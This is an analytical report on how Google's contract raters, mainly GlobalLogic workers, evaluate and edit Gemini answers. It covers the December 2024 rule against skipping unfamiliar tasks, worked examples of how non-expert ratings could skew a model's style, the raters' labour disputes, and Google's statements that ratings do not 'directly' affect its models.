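Raters could still skip a task in two situations: when it contained harmful content that they could evaluate only after signing a special consent form, and when information was missing. The reports differ on how much had to be missing. Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* specifies "completely missing information", such as the full prompt or response. Engadget specifies a big chunk of the information, and PhoneArena's *A new report alleges a change in Google's policies* specifies key information, without which the response makes no sense. All three outlets were retelling TechCrunch's article, so they are probably paraphrasing one rule. But a rater who saw only half an answer could skip it under Engadget's version and would have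 to rate it under Techzine's.

Neither exception lets a rater skip a prompt just because they don't know the subject. PhoneArena describes one exception as covering potentially harmful content in general, which might include bad medical advice. Engadget and Techzine both limit that exception to content that needs a consent form, and an ordinary-looking answer about a heart drug is unlikely to need one.

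### A heart drug question under both rules

Techzine gives a niche cardiology question as an example of a task that raters could once skip. In an invented example of such a question, a user with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome (an extra electrical pathway in the heart) asks whether verapamil is a suitable drug.

Answer A correctly says no, because verapamil can make the heart beat dangerously fast in someone with both conditions, and advises the user to speak to a cardiologist. Answer B says yes, calls verapamil a standard treatment for atrial fibrillation and lists its benefits in tidy bullet points. B's mistake is plausible because doctors do prescribe verapamil for atrial fibrillation in many other patients. A quick search for verapamil and atrial fibrillation, without the syndrome, would seem to confirm B's answer.

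Suppose the task goes to a rater with no medical training, who skips it under the old rule. Google doesn't learn whether the rater prefers A or B, and gets at most a log entry of the skip. The prompt stays unrated unless the system offers it to someone else.

Under the new rule, the same rater reads both answers, sees that both address the question, and slightly prefers B because it is easier to follow. The rater adds the note "I have no medical knowledge." Google receives both the note and the preference for B, which is the wrong answer.

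Both rules depend on raters recognising what they don't know. A rater who found a page recommending verapamil might feel qualified to judge, and would then pick B without skipping the task or writing a note.

### What the note is for

The effect of the new rule depends almost entirely on what Google does with the notes, and none of the reports covers this. Creative Collaboration's *New Google policy instructs Gemini's fact-checkers to act outside their expertise* (2024) suggests that Google could disregard a flagged rating and return the task to the pool, but adds that nobody outside Google can know. This is speculation, though both options are realistic, since annotation software often leaves such choices to whoever runs the project. HumanSignal's *Troubleshooting review workflows and reviewer assignments*, for example, describes a project setting in its software that determines whether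 a rejected annotation goes back to the annotator or leaves the queue.

Suppose ten people rate the verapamil task. One is a cardiac nurse, who picks A. The other nine add the note. Seven of them pick B because it is better laid out, and two pick A.

| What Google does with the nine flagged ratings | Votes for A | Votes for B | Share for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the notes and counts every rating in full | 3 | 7 | 30% |
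| Counts each flagged rating as a quarter of a vote | 1.5 | 1.75 | 46% |
| Counts each flagged rating as a tenth of a vote | 1.2 | 0.7 | 63% |
| Discards the flagged ratings | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Sends the task to nine specialists instead, who all pick A | 10 | 0 | 100% |

If a flagged rating counts for w of a vote, A wins when 1 + 2w > 7w, that is, when w is below 0.2. So the same ten people, following the same instruction, can produce a preference for either answer, depending on w.

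If Google discards the flagged ratings, the new rule gives the same result as the old one, except that nine raters have spent time on the task. Rerouting the task gives the strongest evidence but requires specialists. Google could also keep the nine raters' judgements of the layout and discard only their judgements of the facts. That would fit its public explanation best, but it would need a form that scores layout and facts separately.

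Adding more raters of the same kind wouldn't correct a mistake that most of them share. If Google ignored the notes, 100 people voting in the same proportions would still pick B. Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology did find that comparisons between models generally need more than ten raters per example to be reliable, while one to five is typical, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*. They used data on matters such as toxicity and offensiveness, where people disagree partly because their values differ.

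### "Someone better"

One contractor objected in internal correspondence, saying they had thought the point of skipping "was to increase accuracy by giving it to someone better". Skipping could do that only if GlobalLogic had better-qualified raters and the skipped tasks reached them.

Many of GlobalLogic's "super raters" had master's degrees or doctorates, according to a September 2025 WIRED report that the news agency IANS relays in Sakshi Post's *Google lays off over 200 AI contractors*. One contractor in the report had joined in March 2024, nine months before the rule changed. But a doctorate in history doesn't prepare someone to rate an answer about verapamil, so GlobalLogic would have needed to match the task to the right person.

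If the system offered skipped tasks to raters at random, many would never have reached an expert. Suppose one rater in 20 knows enough cardiology. On average, 20 people would have to open the task to find one who could rate it. If the system withdrew the task after five people had seen it, the chance that at least one was qualified would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent. Some rating systems have such a limit. On Appen's platform, an abandoned task returns to the pool only a set number of times before it needs manual action. None of the reports explains what GlobalLogic did with skipped tasks, and the contractor may not have known either.

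Still, skipping could protect accuracy even if the task never reached a better-qualified rater, because a reward model learns nothing from an unrated prompt but learns the wrong thing from a preference for B. The contractor could therefore be right to worry about the new rule, even if mistaken about where skipped tasks went.

The old rule also had drawbacks. If most raters skip hard prompts, the ratings mainly cover easy ones, and Google learns less about how Gemini handles specialist questions, including whether its answers are readable. Raters could also claim a lack of expertise to avoid tedious work. Both are sensible reasons for the change, though Google is not reported to have given either.

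Google still lets search raters skip some tasks. The *Search Quality Evaluator Guidelines* (2025), the manual for people who rate search results, has a "lack expertise" option for releasing a task. The examples include a query about patterns of cortisol secretion and another about the programming language Python. The March 2024 edition had the same option and examples (Google, 2024). Search raters who release many tasks may have to explain why, and the manual doesn't say who gets a released task next.

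The difference may arise because Google can change how Gemini writes but can't rewrite the web pages its search engine finds. A search rater's opinion of a page's prose is therefore of limited use, but even a rater who knows nothing about cortisol can offer useful feedback on the wording of Gemini's answers.

According to *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026), the September 2025 manual was still current in October 2026. There appears to be no public report from 2025 or 2026 that Google restored the option to skip for Gemini raters or otherwise changed the no-skip rule. This is weak evidence that the rule is still in force, because the original change became public only through a leak and a later change might not have leaked.

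In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 87 percent said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. This suggests that the contractor's complaint was not unusual. However, the survey covered workers at several companies and asked about training, not professional expertise, so it can't show what effect the no-skip rule had.

### Google's reply

Google did not respond to TechCrunch before the story appeared, according to Techzine. It soon sent statements to TechCrunch and Engadget. Android Authority's *Google accused of lowering the bar for how reviewers rate Gemini output* (2024) reproduces the TechCrunch statement, in which spokesperson Shira McNamara said that raters "do not solely review answers for content" but also give feedback on style, format and other factors. She added Google's usual claim that ratings do not directly affect its algorithms.

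A spokesperson also told Engadget that the new wording would not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because Google was asking raters to rate only the parts they understood. For instance, a rater without expertise in a subject could still point out a formatting problem.

This is reasonable, since a rater doesn't need to be a cardiologist to notice that an answer is one enormous paragraph. But it works only if the rater can report the formatting without also choosing a winner on the facts. If the rater has to give one overall preference, they will base it on the parts they understand, and B will win because of its bullet points. If the form has separate scores for truthfulness and format, the rater could score the format and leave truthfulness blank, though it's unclear from the reports whether raters were able to do that.

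Style and substance are also hard to separate in an answer like A. Its advice to speak to a cardiologist affects the tone, and a rater might reasonably find it cautious or unhelpful. But the advice is also good medical advice, and a rater who doesn't understand the danger of verapamil can't tell how badly the user needs it.

Google's reply therefore makes the no-skip rule more relevant to Gemini's style. If raters outside their field judge mainly style, their ratings can influence mainly style. Research on non-expert judges can help answer the separate question of whether these raters would favour confident answers.

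### The benchmark Google pointed to

As further reassurance about accuracy, Google pointed Engadget to FACTS Grounding, a test it had released that week. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built the test from 1,719 examples, and an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash led the first ranking with 83.6 percent (Google DeepMind, 2024). Other language models judge the answers, so the test doesn't depend on contractors' knowledge of subjects such as cardiology.

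But it measures only whether an answer is accurate "with respect to given inputs", meaning that it agrees with material supplied with the question, and not whether the answer is true. If the test supplied a document on verapamil that mentioned the syndrome, a good model should find the warning. The user in the example supplied no document, so the warning would have to come from Gemini's training or from a search.

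A year later, Google DeepMind (2025) extended the benchmark with tests of these abilities. One measures whether a model can answer factual questions from its internal knowledge, and another measures whether it can use search to find and combine information correctly. These tests would have been more relevant to the contractor's worry, but the benchmark did not yet include them when Google replied to Engadget.

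Automated judges can also miss incorrect answers, favour longer ones and give too much weight to formatting, according to Google guidance described in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026). The guidance is about AI judges in general and doesn't show that FACTS Grounding has these faults, but a judge that has them could prefer B for the same reason the untrained rater did.

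### Gemini against Claude

Later in December 2024, TechCrunch reported that contractors were comparing Gemini's answers with those of Anthropic's rival chatbot, Claude. They had up to 30 minutes per prompt to decide which answer was better. The Decoder's *Google pits its Gemini AI against Anthropic's Claude in internal benchmarking tests* lists truthfulness and comprehensiveness among the criteria, and Digital Watch's *Google tests Gemini AI against Anthropic’s Claude* also lists verbosity.

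Thirty minutes is ten times the shortest deadline Alba found for Bard. Under the earlier assumptions about Bard's raters, a rater could check 42 claims in that time, compared with one in three minutes. Extra time can partly make up for missing expertise. A careful rater with half an hour could probably find out that verapamil is dangerous for someone with Wolff-Parkinson-White syndrome. But 30 minutes was a maximum, and it's unclear from the reports whether other Gemini tasks allowed as much.

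Neowin's *Google won't answer if they got permission to train Gemini* explains that contractors recognized Claude partly because it named itself in one answer. Claude's answers also put more emphasis on safety. It refused some prompts it treated as unsafe, and in one case it would not role-play as another AI assistant.

Refusals are awkward to score on these criteria. A refusal that makes no factual claims can be perfectly truthful, but it can hardly be comprehensive. A rater who gave more weight to truthfulness might prefer Claude's refusal to a flawed answer from Gemini, while a rater who gave more weight to comprehensiveness would prefer Gemini's answer. The reports don't give the weights or specify whether raters had to reward or penalise verbosity, which would matter for hedging because disclaimers make an answer longer.

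McNamara told TechCrunch that "in some cases we compare model outputs as part of our evaluation process" and called this standard industry practice. Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use Claude to train competing models without its approval, and Google, an investor in Anthropic, would not say whether it had permission. McNamara described only evaluation, although Neowin's headline suggests that Google trained Gemini on Claude's answers. Ammon News' *Google is using Anthropic's Claude to improve its Gemini AI* quotes a denial: "any claim that we have used Anthropic models to train Gemini is false."

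If that is right, Gemini did not learn its style by imitating Claude's answers. The comparisons could still have affected it indirectly, for example if Google saw that raters preferred Claude's caution on some subjects and adjusted Gemini to match. None of these outlets reports what Google did with the results.

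## What GlobalLogic's Gemini raters said in 2025

GlobalLogic had rated search results for Google for years before it began recruiting teachers, writers and academics in 2023 to work on Google's AI products. Ricardo Levario, who had worked in elementary schools for almost a decade, started on 1 May 2023 as one of its first 25 super raters, according to *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025), a report for The Nation. By that summer the company was hiring up to 20 people a week.

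In February 2025, the Alphabet Workers Union put GlobalLogic's workforce at about 1,800, according to Eidelson's Bloomberg report, *Alphabet AI workers were illegally silenced about pay, complaint alleges* (2025). By late May, after hundreds of layoffs, the workforce was about 1,400. Shannon Wait, an organiser for the union, told Fraizer that Google may rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers at seven to ten suppliers. If so, GlobalLogic employed at most about 15 percent of them, and its raters can't speak for the rest.

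The workforce consisted of generalist raters and better-paid super raters. The Alphabet Workers Union's *GlobalLogic Pay Parity Letter* cites the workers' own survey, in which generalists earned an average of $17.47 an hour and super raters $21.85. Some super raters had started on $28 to $32 in 2023. Allwork.Space's *Hundreds Of Google AI Workers Fired As Company Clamps Down On Organizing* (2025) cites a September 2025 WIRED report that GlobalLogic still paid that much to super raters it employed directly, while those hired through staffing firms made as little as $18 to $22 for the same tasks. The low average in the survey suggests that most super raters were on the lower pay by then. If they all earned either $20 or $30, fewer than one in five would have been on the higher rate.

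### Scoring, editing and rewriting

Levario often graded and rewrote the chatbot's answers, and he drafted detailed instructions that Google used in training its products. The Christian Science Monitor's *These English PhDs helped train Google's AI bot*, from June 2024, describes similar work. Hayes Hightower Cooper, one of half a dozen GlobalLogic workers in the article, rated answers on grammar, clarity and sensitivity, among other things. He had recently worked on an answer about whether Rohit Sharma or Virat Kohli was the best cricketer. The chatbot chose Sharma on batting averages, then switched to Kohli on match wins. A good rewrite might say that the answer depends on the measure, which is a hedge but more accurate than either verdict.

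Cooper also handled questions such as "Should women be allowed to have children?", which needed a separate "trust and safety" reading. Raters sometimes disagreed about how to word an answer, such as the answer to "Why is the rapidly aging population in Asia a bad thing?" Allison Harbin, a former colleague with a doctorate in English, complained that the people who had the final say were not ethicists. If Google trained Gemini on the agreed answers, the way it answers sensitive questions could reflect the taste of those few people more than the average opinion of hundreds of raters.

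The volume of work varied widely. One worker, in testimony that seven others cosigned, described doing close to a thousand tasks a day. Mariangela Mihai, an anthropologist, said she completed 12,000 in four days with a team of four. If four people shared those equally and worked eight hours a day, each task took about 38 seconds. That is too little time to rewrite a long answer, so these were probably quick labelling tasks. Later the same year, other contractors had up to 30 minutes to compare Gemini with Claude.

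### Faster work on unfamiliar subjects

In September 2025, the Guardian published a report on Google's raters, which Tangermann relays for Futurism in *It Turns Out That Google’s AI Is Being Trained by an Army*. Raters told the newspaper about tight deadlines and rapidly changing guidelines. Some had to verify answers about architecture, astrophysics and medicine without special expertise, and since December 2024 they could no longer skip tasks for lack of expertise.

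One woman under pressure to go faster was editing answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer, not just choosing between them. She pictured someone sitting in a car, learning of the diagnosis "and googling what I'm editing". Her account is more specific than most, but Tangermann doesn't report what she changed, whether she had sources to work from, or whether anyone with medical training checked her work.

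The workers in WIRED's report also complained of strict time limits that put speed ahead of quality, according to Allwork.Space. Neither Tangermann nor Allwork.Space gives the length of these limits, so we can't assume that the three-minute deadlines in the Bard documents still applied.

The changing guidelines could also have affected Gemini's style if engineers combined old and new ratings. Suppose raters compare 500 pairs of answers under a guideline that favours disclaimers, and pick the answer with a disclaimer 80 percent of the time. The guideline then changes, and in the next 500 pairs they pick it only 20 percent of the time. If engineers pool all 1,000 choices, the answer with a disclaimer wins exactly half the time, and the reward model learns no preference. For the model to learn the new rule, the engineers would have to discard the old ratings or give them less weight.

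Fraizer also says that GlobalLogic expected content moderators to maintain 97 percent accuracy and forbade them to ask each other too many questions. If "accuracy" meant agreement with a reviewer, the safest rating was the one the reviewer would probably give. That would make ratings more consistent, but workers would also pick up any mistaken habits their reviewers had.

Another GlobalLogic rater told the Guardian that workers did their work with "no idea where it was going" or how anyone was using it. The 2023 raters said much the same about Bard. Harbin did learn that GlobalLogic presented one of her edited answers to Google executives. This shows that someone valued the edit, but not that Google trained Gemini on it.

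### Why rewriting bears more directly on style

The outlets that relayed WIRED's report describe the aim of the super raters' editing in similar terms. Sakshi Post says the raters made answers sound "more natural and accurate", while HR Grapevine's *'Cut off'* describes the goal as "reliable and human-like" answers. Pavithran's *Google mass layoff* adds that answers had to be properly sourced. All three paraphrase the same article, and none quotes a guideline that defines "natural".

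A rater who scores answers can only choose among wordings that the chatbot has already produced. If both answers open with "It is important to note", picking one tells the reward model nothing about whether to drop the phrase. An editor can simply delete it. If the edited answer then becomes a demonstration, the model learns from every word of it. Training reduces this sum:

−Σ log P(next word | prompt and the words so far)

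P is the probability the model gives to the word the editor used (strictly, to each token, which may be only part of a word). Suppose the model would begin an answer with "It" 60 percent of the time and "Doctors" 10 percent of the time, and the editor's version begins with "Doctors". That word adds −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, to the sum. If training raises its probability to 50 percent, it adds only about 0.7. The probabilities must add up to 100 percent, so other openings, including "It", become less likely.

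An invented example on bladder cancer shows what this could do to hedging. Suppose the chatbot writes:

"It is important to note that chemotherapy may potentially be given before surgery to some patients with muscle-invasive bladder cancer."

An editor who wants it to sound natural might change this to:

"Doctors give chemotherapy before surgery for bladder cancer that has grown into the muscle."

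This reads much better. "It is important to note" was padding, and "may potentially" was redundant. But "some patients" was useful, because the standard treatment includes cisplatin, a drug that can damage the kidneys, and many patients are not well enough to take it. An oncologist would probably have kept those two words. GlobalLogic recruited many of its super raters for their writing, and a good writer with no medical training can't easily tell which hedges are medically necessary.

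Natural writing can express uncertainty, though. People often say "probably" and "I think", and an editor could add such words to a stiff answer. The example shows how hurried editing could remove useful hedges, but it doesn't show that GlobalLogic's editors usually removed them.

Rewrites affect the model more directly, but scores can have a stronger effect because they can exaggerate a shared taste that rewrites would only reproduce. If editors cut a disclaimer from 70 of 100 similar answers, a model that imitates them perfectly will omit it about 70 percent of the time. With RLHF, a weak penalty can turn a 73 percent preference into something the chatbot does almost always.

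Google could have used the rewrites as demonstrations to train Gemini, paired each with the original answer and marked the rewrite as better, or counted the corrections to measure how well Gemini was doing. On its marketing page *AI, ML & Data Ops Solutions*, GlobalLogic offers clients both RLHF and supervised fine-tuning (training on demonstrations) and claims that its raters "directly enhance model capabilities". The page doesn't name Google as a client for either service, and Google told the Guardian that raters' feedback does not directly affect its models.

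Pay may also have discouraged experienced raters from editing, the work that could affect Gemini's style most directly. In their letter, the raters said colleagues were turning down editor and reviewer roles because they paid no better. In their survey, 70 percent of those who had been promoted got no raise with the promotion.

### Levario's dismissal and the August layoffs

On 21 January 2025, Levario and other union members used GlobalLogic's internal social channels to send colleagues a survey about pay and conditions. Two weeks later the company banned using those channels during working hours, according to Fraizer. But the union describes the policy as a ban on discussing wages there, with other non-work topics still allowed. In a recording the union shared with Eidelson, a manager encouraged staff to post memes but said talk of money and benefits was not "really work-appropriate to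 share with everyone".

Levario filed a whistleblower complaint with Hitachi, and GlobalLogic fired him within days for violating the new policy. On 18 February the union filed a complaint with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), alleging that both the policy and the dismissal were illegal. GlobalLogic later fired another super rater, Michael Bailey, after he shared a recording of his own disciplinary meeting in a private chat for union members.

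In August 2025 more than 200 contractors were laid off in at least two rounds. Many workers told WIRED that this was retaliation for their protests. One of those laid off, Andrew Lauzon, asked why his contract had ended and was told it was a "ramp-down on the project". GlobalLogic declined to comment to WIRED. Its headcount had fallen sharply earlier in the year, so the timing alone doesn't show that the company was targeting organisers.

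As in 2023, Google said it was not the employer. "These individuals are employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet," it told Eidelson in February, and it gave WIRED a similar reply in September. But in April 2026 the NLRB treated Google as a joint employer of workers at a different supplier, Accenture, and Google said it would appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling* (2026).

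The complaint about the ban on discussing pay was still open in December 2025, with no decision or settlement, according to the NLRB's docket page, *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers* (2025). The union filed another charge, over a dismissal, on 30 May 2025, and a second NLRB docket page, also titled *GlobalLogic and Hitachi, Joint Employers* (2025), lists that case as open too. The allegations of retaliation therefore remain unproven. The board lacked enough members to decide cases for much of 2025, which may explain part of the delay.

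### Witnesses with a grievance

The dispute gave raters a reason to talk to reporters, but those still employed had more to lose by doing so than those who had already lost their jobs. A generalist rater whom WIRED called Alex said they were "afraid that if we talk, we're going to get fired or laid off", as Pavithran relays. Contented raters also had little reason to contact a journalist, so the number of complaints is a poor guide to how common the problems were.

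Like Stackhouse in 2023, several of the witnesses were campaigning for better conditions, and stressing how much Gemini depended on them helped their case. In their letter, they call themselves "essential contributors" to the accuracy and safety of Google's AI. The raters were badly placed to check how much influence they had, so we should be more cautious about such claims than about their descriptions of daily tasks. Saying that they edited answers for grammar and flow also did much less for their campaign.

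The Monitor's article makes those descriptions more credible because it covers the same kind of work seven months before the survey and the firings. But its sources weren't neutral, since roughly 120 workers had already joined a WhatsApp group to fight for better wages, and some had started a petition.

There are also fewer independent witnesses than one would expect from the number of articles. Levario spoke to Bloomberg, The Nation and WIRED, and another rater, Rachael Sawyer, spoke to both The Nation and the Guardian. The bladder cancer story comes from one person. Allwork.Space, HR Grapevine, Sakshi Post and Pavithran all repeat the same WIRED report.

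No GlobalLogic rater appears to have given new public testimony about Gemini in 2026. The closest account is from a freelancer whom Bianet, a Turkish news site, calls Victoria. She trained a leading AI lab's model through an intermediary other than GlobalLogic, and said the client sharply cut the time for each task, withheld pay for overruns and kept changing the guidelines. In a job advert that closed in April 2026, Revature sought an *Entry Level Super Rater* who could work on a "system-generated timer" and adapt to swift changes in policy, preferably with a master's degree in a field such as English or journalism. The job title and conditions match those at GlobalLogic, but the advert does not mention GlobalLogic or Google.

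## Google's claim that ratings do not directly affect its models

Only Google knows what happened to the raters' work after they submitted it. The company made a public statement about this in each of the three rounds of press coverage, and worded it differently each time.

In July 2023, Google told Alba that the sliding scale was for getting feedback "to improve these models", and immediately added that such ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models". In its December 2024 statement to Engadget, Google dropped the word "improve" and called the ratings, taken together, a helpful data point for measuring its systems. The TechCrunch version, which Android Authority reproduces, includes the same denial. Tangermann quotes only fragments of the September 2025 statement to the Guardian, so the last column of the table may be incomplete.

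| | July 2023 | December 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose ratings | "Such ratings", in reply to questions about Bard | Ratings from "many different Google products and platforms" | Ratings from "quality raters" |
| What they are for | "to improve these models" | To "measure how well our systems are working" | To "measure how well our systems are working" |
| What they do not directly affect | "the output of our models" | "our algorithms" | "our algorithms or models" |

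Google gave improving the models as a purpose only in its 2023 statement. It also told Alba that year that it wasn't relying only on raters to improve the AI, which implies it relied on them to some extent.

Google also changed what it said the ratings don't affect. A rating can't affect the output on the rater's screen, because the chatbot has already written it. The word "algorithms" leaves a different gap, because training changes a model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its answers), not the code that runs it. An engineer could train a model on ratings and still deny that they affect the algorithm. A press officer probably didn't intend this distinction, and the 2025 wording closes the gap by adding "or models", but all three statements include the word "directly".

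Google has made other denials without such a qualifier. In the same 2023 article, it told Alba that Bard "is not trained on any data from ShareGPT or ChatGPT" (ShareGPT is a site where people post their ChatGPT conversations). It later denied, also without qualification, that it had used Anthropic's models to train Gemini. Google has not been reported to make an unqualified denial that it trains models on these raters' work. One innocent explanation is that raters do so many kinds of task that such a denial would be wrong for a few of them. Even then, some ratings would have an effect that Google did not want to deny.

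The 2023 and 2024 statements also refer to "ratings," an odd word for the answers that GlobalLogic's super raters rewrote, so the denials may not cover rewriting.

### A sentence from Search

Google had been making a similar denial about its search engine for years. In 2023, Search Engine Land reported that Google "has always said" that raters' feedback doesn't directly affect search rankings but could help it evaluate changes. Google still says on a help page that raters' responses "don't directly impact how our search results are ranked". The 2025 statement also uses the term "quality raters", the usual job title in Search.

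For Search, Google uses the word "directly" to answer a question that website owners ask. A bakery whose page gets a low mark from a rater, for example, wants to know whether the page will drop in the results. Google says it won't, because it uses the mark to judge the search engine and not the bakery.

The raters' scores can still change what people see, because Google uses them to judge proposed changes to Search. In a transcript included in Search Engine Roundtable's *Video On Google Search Quality Evaluators/Raters*, Google says that when it is considering a change, many raters each review hundreds to thousands of searches. NPR quotes Danny Sullivan, Google's public liaison for Search, calling their feedback "a key part of our evaluation process". A bakery could therefore drop in the results because raters preferred a new version of Search that happens to rank it lower.

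The denial means less when Google applies it to a chatbot. Nobody owns the answer a rater marks down, and the chatbot may never write that exact answer again. The phrase "not directly" leaves open whether many ratings together change how the chatbot writes later answers, which is what matters to users.

### Three readings of "not directly"

On the most reassuring reading, Google trains Gemini on preferences from other people and uses the ratings from the raters in the news only to evaluate it. This closely fits the phrase "measure how well our systems are working". Keeping the two kinds of rating apart also makes technical sense, because a chatbot trained on the test prompts would look better on the test than it really is. In its overview of the Gemini app, Google says it removes evaluation data from the bulk text used in early training for this reason.

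But Google can keep test prompts separate from training prompts and still give both to the same raters. The same person could rate one of each within minutes, with nothing on the screen to distinguish them.

Alternatively, the ratings may train a reward model, which in turn trains the chatbot. The ratings would then affect the chatbot indirectly, because it is not trained on them itself. This explanation best fits the phrase "to improve these models", but it fits the 2025 statement only if "directly" is read narrowly, to exclude influence through a reward model.

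The phrase "in aggregate" shows how a company could make that denial in good faith. In the earlier example, raters choose a confident answer over a hedged one 73 times out of 100, which puts the confident answer 0.99 points ahead in the reward model. If one rater changes their mind, the gap falls to 0.94. With 73,000 choices out of 100,000, one change moves the gap by only about 0.00005, so each rating has almost no effect even though the whole gap comes from the ratings.

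The remaining possibility is that Google doesn't train on these ratings but uses the average scores to choose which version of the model to release. This would be consistent with every statement, because the scores would measure how well the systems work and help improve the product without entering the training data.

Measuring a model is hard to separate from influencing it in practice. Google wouldn't pay large numbers of raters for scores that nobody acts on. If the scores can delay a release or decide between two candidate models, the raters are influencing the chatbot, though perhaps not very often.

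All of the readings can also be true at once, of different ratings or even of the same one. Engineers could use a comparison to choose between two versions in March and add it to the reward model's training data in June.

### How choosing a version changes the style

An invented example shows how selection alone could make a chatbot sound more confident. The current chatbot hedges in 40 percent of its factual answers. Engineers train two candidates to replace it, using new documents and no ratings. The candidates are equally accurate, but by chance X hedges in 45 percent of its answers and Y in 35 percent.

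Raters then see 10,000 prompts, each with one answer from X and one from Y. When only one of the answers hedges, they pick the other one 60 percent of the time. When both hedge or neither does, they split evenly. Y's expected share of the wins is:

0.5 + (0.45 − 0.35) × (0.60 − 0.50) = 0.51

So Y wins about 5,100 comparisons to X's 4,900. The lead is tiny, but the engineers have to release something, so they release Y. The new chatbot hedges in 35 percent of its factual answers, down from 40. If the winner hedges five percentage points less in each of the next four releases, the figure falls to 15 percent, even though none of the five versions was trained on the ratings.

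The drift would be slower and less steady with a smaller test. With 10,000 comparisons, Y comes out ahead about 98 percent of the time. With 1,000, it comes out ahead about 74 percent of the time, so X would win roughly one release in four.

Real candidates also differ in more than tone. Suppose X is right and Y is wrong on 4 percent of the prompts, and they are equally accurate on the rest. A rater who notices the mistake always picks X. X then wins overall if raters notice more than about half of those mistakes; otherwise Y wins. Selecting by rater score therefore doesn't necessarily favour confidence, because the result depends on whether raters notice enough errors to outweigh their preferences about wording.

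Selecting among candidate models gives raters less influence over the chatbot's style than training on their preferences does. If all the candidates hedge in 40 percent of their answers, the raters can't choose one that hedges in 15 percent. Training with a reward model can push the chatbot towards a style that no candidate started with.

Google does compare versions in this way. Its report on the first Gemini models includes raters' scores for Gemini against the older Bard, and its spokesperson described the comparisons with Claude as part of evaluation. But no document considered here identifies a release that Google chose or held back because of rater scores. The example shows what could happen between Bard and Gemini, but the size of any real effect is unknown.

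### What Google's own documents describe

Google's researchers were using human judgements to train chatbots before Bard existed. The LaMDA researchers trained their model to predict the labels that crowdworkers gave its responses. LaMDA could then score several possible responses, filter out those it predicted to be unsafe and choose the best of the rest. The LaMDA paper came out in 2022, before contract raters reported seeing chatbot answers in their queue, so it doesn't show that Google used their work in the same way.

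Google's technical report on the first Gemini models and its overview of the Gemini app both describe training on demonstrations and preferences. Google last updated the overview in July 2024, between the first two denials, and explains there that it optimises the model to give "the most widely preferred responses based on the feedback it receives".

The overview's section on human feedback and evaluation says that evaluators assess the quality of Gemini's responses, identify what could be better and suggest solutions. It then states, "This feedback becomes part of the Gemini learning process", and refers the reader back to the section on post-training.

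This is the strongest evidence in Google's own words against the idea that evaluators only take measurements. It is hard to reconcile with the December 2024 statement unless "directly" has a narrow meaning or the evaluators in the overview are different people from the raters in the news. They might be different people, since the overview never names the evaluators' employer, and people who suggest solutions sound more like GlobalLogic's super raters than like someone picking between two answers on a timer. "Becomes part of" could also mean only that an engineer reads the comments and fixes a problem.

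Gemini is also not supposed to endorse a particular viewpoint on controversial social or political issues, and Google writes that it will use feedback on responses about these issues "to train Gemini to better address them". So the aim of hedging comes from a policy, and the feedback helps Gemini meet it. The feedback could come from raters, users or both.

Human preferences could also matter when Gemini chooses which answer to show. According to the overview, Gemini drafts several answers, checks them for safety, ranks those that pass by quality and shows the user the best. Google doesn't explain where the quality score comes from. If it comes from a model trained on ratings, raters' tastes could affect what users read without changing the chatbot. For example, if each of four independent drafts has a 50 percent chance of hedging, and the ranking always puts unhedged drafts first, the user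 sees an unhedged answer 94 percent of the time.

Stanford CRFM, a Stanford University research centre, scores AI developers on how much they disclose. In its answers for the centre's 2025 *Google Transparency Report*, Google lists human preference data and instruction data it has vetted as parts of its model's post-training dataset. It also lists "reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback" among the safety measures for Gemini 2.5 Pro. So Google was still using people's preferences to train the generation of Gemini models that was current when the Guardian published its report.

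Together, these documents show that some human ratings play a part in training Google's chatbots. Google's denials could still be accurate in a narrower sense, if the raters who spoke to reporters belonged to a workforce that only evaluated the chatbots.

### Whose ratings go where

We don't know which supplier's work Google used at each stage. It could have used Appen's comparisons to train the reward model and GlobalLogic's for evaluation, or the other way round, or mixed them. The arrangement may also have changed when Google ended Appen's contract in 2024.

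Stanford CRFM asked Google for its main sources of new human-generated data, the instructions it gives the people who produce the data, and their pay, location and protections. Google got no points on any of the three questions. The question about sources required little detail, since its sample answer is one sentence naming an internal annotation team and an outside vendor.

Google said it withheld the sources for safety and security, because detailed reporting would give attackers "a roadmap" for reconstructing or manipulating the training data. This concern has some merit, since someone who knew which company supplied Gemini's preference data could apply for a job there and submit misleading ratings. But reporters have already named several suppliers, so an attacker already has a short list. Google could also say whether contract raters' preferences enter training at all without naming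 any company, which would be of little use to an attacker.

Google addressed instructions and labour practices by describing guidelines it developed with the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation. The guidelines recommend choosing appropriate workers for each task and setting up clear, regular communication with them. But workers told Alba that they could reach Google only through a comments box on each task, and GlobalLogic's raters said they later had to rate subjects they didn't know.

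This mismatch has at least two explanations. Google may apply the guidelines to the people who produce its training data, and the raters in the news may not be among them. That would support its denials. Or the guidelines may cover these raters too, and Google may fall short of them. Google told Stanford CRFM that it had piloted the guidelines on a few projects and later extended them across the organisation, but it gave no dates or project names, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

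The documents also omit how many comparisons Google uses, how it weights different kinds of raters, and what it does with ratings that have notes attached. Even if Google confirmed that GlobalLogic's ratings trained a reward model, we wouldn't know what share of the model's training data they made up.

### What the antitrust case revealed about Search

Search is the only Google product for which outsiders have seen evidence, some of it given under oath, of how the company uses its raters' scores. In August 2024, the US government won its lawsuit against Google for illegally maintaining a monopoly in online search. The US District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) then had to decide which data Google should share with competitors, so its ruling on remedies describes what Google trains its ranking models on.

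One of these models is RankEmbed, which finds pages that match the meaning of a query even if they don't contain its exact words. According to the ruling, RankEmbed and its later version, RankEmbedBERT, rely on two main sources of data. One is a portion of 70 days of search logs (the percentage is redacted), and the other is scores from human raters, which Google also uses "to measure the quality of organic search results" (the results that aren't adverts). The court based this partly on testimony from Pandu Nayak, Google's vice president of Search.

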